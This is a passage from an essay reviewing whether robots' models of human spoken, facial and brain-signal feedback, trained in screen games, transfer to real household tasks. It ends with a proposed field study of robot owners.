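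The measure is strict, so four or five out of ten is a better result than it sounds. The participants gave 1,888 spoken signals, or about 24 of praise and 24 of blame per person in each task if they divided evenly. A person whose habits never changed, and who used one phrase 40% of the time and another 30%, would have the same favourite in all four samples only about one time in four.

The ranking can change between tasks, as long as most of what people say in a new task is something they also said in training, with the same meaning. Austermann does not report that overlap, and her recognition rate doesn't measure it, because she trained and tested the program on recordings from the same set of tasks. A better check would be to train the program on three games and test it on the fourth.

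### Dog Training as a control

Austermann included "Dog Training" partly to find out whether people treat the robot differently away from the screen. Participants judged how the AIBO carried out commands with its body, rather than which picture or column it chose on the screen. Austermann saw no difference between this feedback and the feedback they gave in the screen games.

This is mildly encouraging, but it tests only one change. The same people gave feedback to the same robot in the same experiment, and they were still teaching it something easy. An operator controlled the AIBO, so it never failed the way a robot does when its software gets its surroundings wrong. Austermann also gives no figures for the comparison, and a study of ten people could easily miss a small difference.

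She leaves the question open in her conclusion. She writes that answering it for household commands would require robots that can do useful chores, and she did not have one.

### From a driving game to a sorting robot

Later researchers tested this kind of transfer using faces instead of words and touch. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded 17 people watching a simulated taxi drive around a grid, following a deliberately imperfect script. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car.

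As in Austermann's games, the program labelled the viewer's reaction to each event with that event's value. The researchers paid viewers in proportion to the taxi's earnings so that they would want what the program counted as good. The researchers did not ask for feedback, and said only that they were recording reactions for research. A neural network then learned to predict the value of an event from movements of the face and head. It received no information about the state of the game, so it could in principle work with any task.

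The reactions were hard to interpret. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the three events by value, and only one did reliably better than chance. The network also beat chance on episodes it had not trained on, from the same 17 people.

Cui and colleagues then had ten new people watch the same game, with a taxi that adjusted its behaviour according to their facial expressions. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than one moving at random would, and in seven, the program ended up favouring a reward function that leads to the best driving.

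Fourteen of the 17 original viewers had also watched a robot arm do a different task, sorting rubbish. The arm earned 2 points for recycling a can and lost 1 for recycling anything else. Each person saw seven of eight scripted movements. The researchers retrained the network to output only positive or negative, and averaged its outputs over each whole movement because they suspected that people were reacting to longer actions than in the taxi game. The network's ranking of the eight movements agreed fairly well with the true ranking. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.70 (*p* = 0.034).

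So something learned in a game did carry over to a physical robot. But each movement's score averaged the reactions of about 12 people, while a household robot usually has one person's reaction to one mistake. Cui and colleagues also never tested new people and a new task together. Their viewers sat in an isolated room with nothing to do except watch, conditions that are rare when a robot is clearing the table at home.

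### What the words refer to

Words of praise and blame should carry over to new tasks more easily than facial expressions, because "good" means much the same in a game and in a kitchen. It is harder for the robot to tell what the speaker is calling good. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs of people play a game in which one player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. The other player could see what each shape was worth and sent freely worded messages after each of ten rounds.

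Their program splits a message into its sentiment, *ζ*, and a list **f** of the features it is about, such as blue squares. It then looks for values **w** of those features that make

*ζ* ≈ **f** · **w**

For "keep it up excellent", **f** counts the shapes the robot has just collected. For "I think yellow is bad", it contains only yellow. For "top left would have been better", it counts the shapes in the top left corner, where the robot did not go.

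The program gives that last message the same strongly positive sentiment as "keep it up excellent". A robot that classified reactions only by how positive the words are would mistake the complaint for praise. Users have little reason to talk this way in games like "Find Same Images", because the right picture is obvious and the round is over. In a kitchen, people would naturally say "the other cupboard would have been better".

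Teachers also moved from mostly describing the shapes towards simple praise and criticism as the learner improved. They went back to describing on the sixth level, where learners scored badly. An owner may likewise just say "good" and "wrong" by the end of a training game in which the robot seems to have learned, then may start explaining again when the robot does badly at its first real chore. The feedback model would have few examples of those explanations.

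Sumers and colleagues built three programs that learned from new teachers, and the best came close to human learners. The researchers also varied the teachers' preferences by reassigning the values of shapes and colours. But the game stayed the same, and two of the programs linked words to features using rules specific to that game.

### Brain signals and the timing of an error

In *Flexible online adaptation of learning strategy using EEG-based reinforcement signals*, Kim, Kirchner and Kirchner used an involuntary brain signal called an error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can detect when someone sees a robot do something wrong. The signal varies between people, so the researchers first calibrated a detector for each of their eight participants.

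The calibration closely resembles Austermann's training task. Each person watched a robot arm respond to gestures named on a monitor, while a script determined which responses were wrong. This gave 480 correct and 60 wrong movements per person, each with a known starting time. The participants then made the gestures themselves, and the arm received a reward of 1 if the detector found no error signal and −0.25 if it found one. The arm learned which movement went with which gesture, and could add a new gesture partway through. How well it learned depended on the detector's accuracy.

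The detector therefore carried over from watching a scripted robot to controlling a learning one. But the arm and its basic movements were the same in both, and a movement to the left is wrong from the moment it begins. During a longer action, nobody knows exactly when the viewer notices the mistake. Kim and colleagues point out that this moment varies between people and actions, and they used two overlapping time windows to allow for it. A robot wiping a table would have the same problem with spoken feedback, because "no" might refer to the last stroke or to the choice of cloth.

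### New people and repeated failures

Recent work on robot failure shows how much accuracy depends on the similarity between training and test. Liu, Parreira and Ju (2025), in *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, analysed recordings of 26 people talking to a robot that failed three times in a row. They trained a separate model for each person:

| Training and test data from the same person | Average accuracy |
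|---|---|
| Moments before and after all the errors, in both training and test | 93.5% |
| Trained on the first error, tested on the later ones | 74.0% |

The drop suggests that a person's reaction to one failure only partly predicts their reaction to the next, even within a single conversation. But the higher figure is probably inflated. Liu and colleagues shuffled each person's data before splitting it into training and test sets, so almost identical moments could appear in both. All the examples without an error also came from before the first failure, so the model could have picked up anything else that changed over time. The real drop may be smaller than 19.5 points.

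Liu and colleagues did not test their models on unfamiliar people, but a competition whose results were published in July 2026 included such a test. In that competition, described in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), models had to tell from webcam recordings whether someone was watching a failure or an ordinary scene. The organisers' own model trained on 36 people and scored a balanced accuracy of 0.504 on nine others, where chance is 0.5. In a related task, a model had to tell from people's faces whether they expected an action to end badly. It scored 0.564 on six new people, on a measure where chance is also 0.5.

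These models were only baselines, and all three teams that submitted valid entries beat them in at least one task. The viewers were watching videos of other people's problems, so they had little reason to react strongly. Still, the results favour training on the individual. Even special equipment may not remove that step. *Why the face?* (2025) describes a neck-worn sensor that improved error detection by 12–15% over ordinary video frames, but the system needs a calibration round.

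### What changes outside the game

Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026, *Signal or 'Noise'*) left a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for three weeks with no experimenter present. It served 49 people and made 43 errors, such as failing to grip a cup or brewing without a capsule. People visibly reacted to all but one of these real failures, but very differently from the way people react when teaching a robot a game.

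People reacted an average of 18.81 seconds after the error first became visible. Austermann's robot waits 15 seconds for feedback before it moves on, so it would treat some of these errors as having drawn no response and then attribute the late reaction to its next action. The standard deviation was 36.56 seconds, so a few very late reactions probably raised the average. People may not realise that a capsule is missing until hot water comes out.

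Some of the common signals were also ambiguous. People smiled after 60% of the errors, but they also smiled at times unrelated to errors in 62% of the interactions, so a smile evidently doesn't mean that the robot has done well. Grimacing was a better clue, since it followed 21% of the errors and never appeared otherwise. People physically helped the robot after 44% of the errors. An on-screen training game would never record this, because a user can't hand a cup to a picture.

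Some people thought the robot arm was making a mistake when it gripped a cup tightly or took two cups at once, although Stiber and colleagues had designed it to do both. The designer of a game can choose moves that everyone judges in the same way, but real work includes many actions whose purpose the user can't see. A robot that learned from the resulting complaints might start taking only one cup and burn somebody's fingers.

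Feedback is harder to recognise when other people are in the room. Groups spoke an average of 68.6 sentences per interaction, compared with 3.07 for people on their own, and much of what they said had nothing to do with the robot. People spoke to the robot after only 14% of the errors, though the arm did not talk, which probably discouraged them. A household robot would also overhear "good girl" and "stop that" meant for a child or a dog. Training with one user gives the feedback model no examples of speech it should ignore.

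People's feedback changes again as they get used to the robot. Of the seven people who came back to the coffee robot, three reacted when it got a step right that it had previously got wrong. One said "oh it worked this time". Three of the seven also stopped paying close attention, for instance by walking away or looking at their phones. The owner of a newly trained robot may change in a similar way, and will also learn that it sometimes misunderstands. Some owners will then speak slowly and clearly, which Austermann wanted to prevent during training.

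Participants in the thesis had little at stake when the AIBO pointed at a teapot. If a robot drops a full cup, its owner may shout or grab the robot, which is nothing like the mild "wrong" of the game. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) notes earlier findings that people respond differently to more severe errors, and *RFM-HRI* (2026) warns that recordings of conversations with robots differ substantially from urgent medical tasks. A shout might be easy to recognise as blame, but a busy person's sigh of minor annoyance could be the more common problem.

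The same owner may give different feedback for the same chores if the robot's body changes, as the difference in how people touched the AIBO and the humanoid suggests.

### A test for one household robot

A fairly small field study could measure how much of the training carries over to other tasks. Thirty owners would train the same kind of robot with a game on a screen. The researchers would then freeze each owner's feedback model and let the robot use it during real chores, such as fetching cups and delivering the newspaper. They would record its performance the next day and again after a month. The robot would need to keep using the model between the two measurements so that owners experience its mistakes.

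The robot's natural errors would probably be too rare, so it should also make some planned ones. A few should be errors that can't occur in the game, such as arriving late, blocking a doorway or spilling a little water. Each evening, the owner could watch short clips and mark his or her own reactions as pleased, displeased or not meant for the robot. The researchers should not use the robot's own rating of a move to decide whether a reaction was praise or blame, since that would assume what they want to test.

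The score should be the average of the accuracy on praise and the accuracy on blame. Otherwise, if owners were pleased 95% of the time, a model that always guessed praise would score 95%. With ten displeased reactions per owner on each date, the estimate for blame would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, assuming accuracy is around 80% and varies between owners with a standard deviation of ten points.

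The owners should also play the screen game again on both dates, to separate the effect of the task from the effect of time:

| Comparison | What a lower second score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Game and chores, next day | People give different feedback during real work |
| Game next day and after a month | The owner's habits have changed |
| Chores next day and after a month | Habits have changed, or the owner now treats the robot differently at work |
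| Trained model and a general speech model, during chores | Training with the individual owner was worth doing |

The last comparison is the most important for a manufacturer. A feedback model could score ten points lower in the kitchen than in the game and still be much better than software not trained on the owner's feedback. But if a general model already correctly interprets everything the owner says, the feedback model would be useless even if its score didn't drop.

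The pattern of losses would also show what to change. If the model did badly on the first day, the game would need more realistic mistakes, interruptions and delays. If it did well on the first day but badly after a month, a few minutes of retraining might be enough, using examples already collected in the second session of the game.
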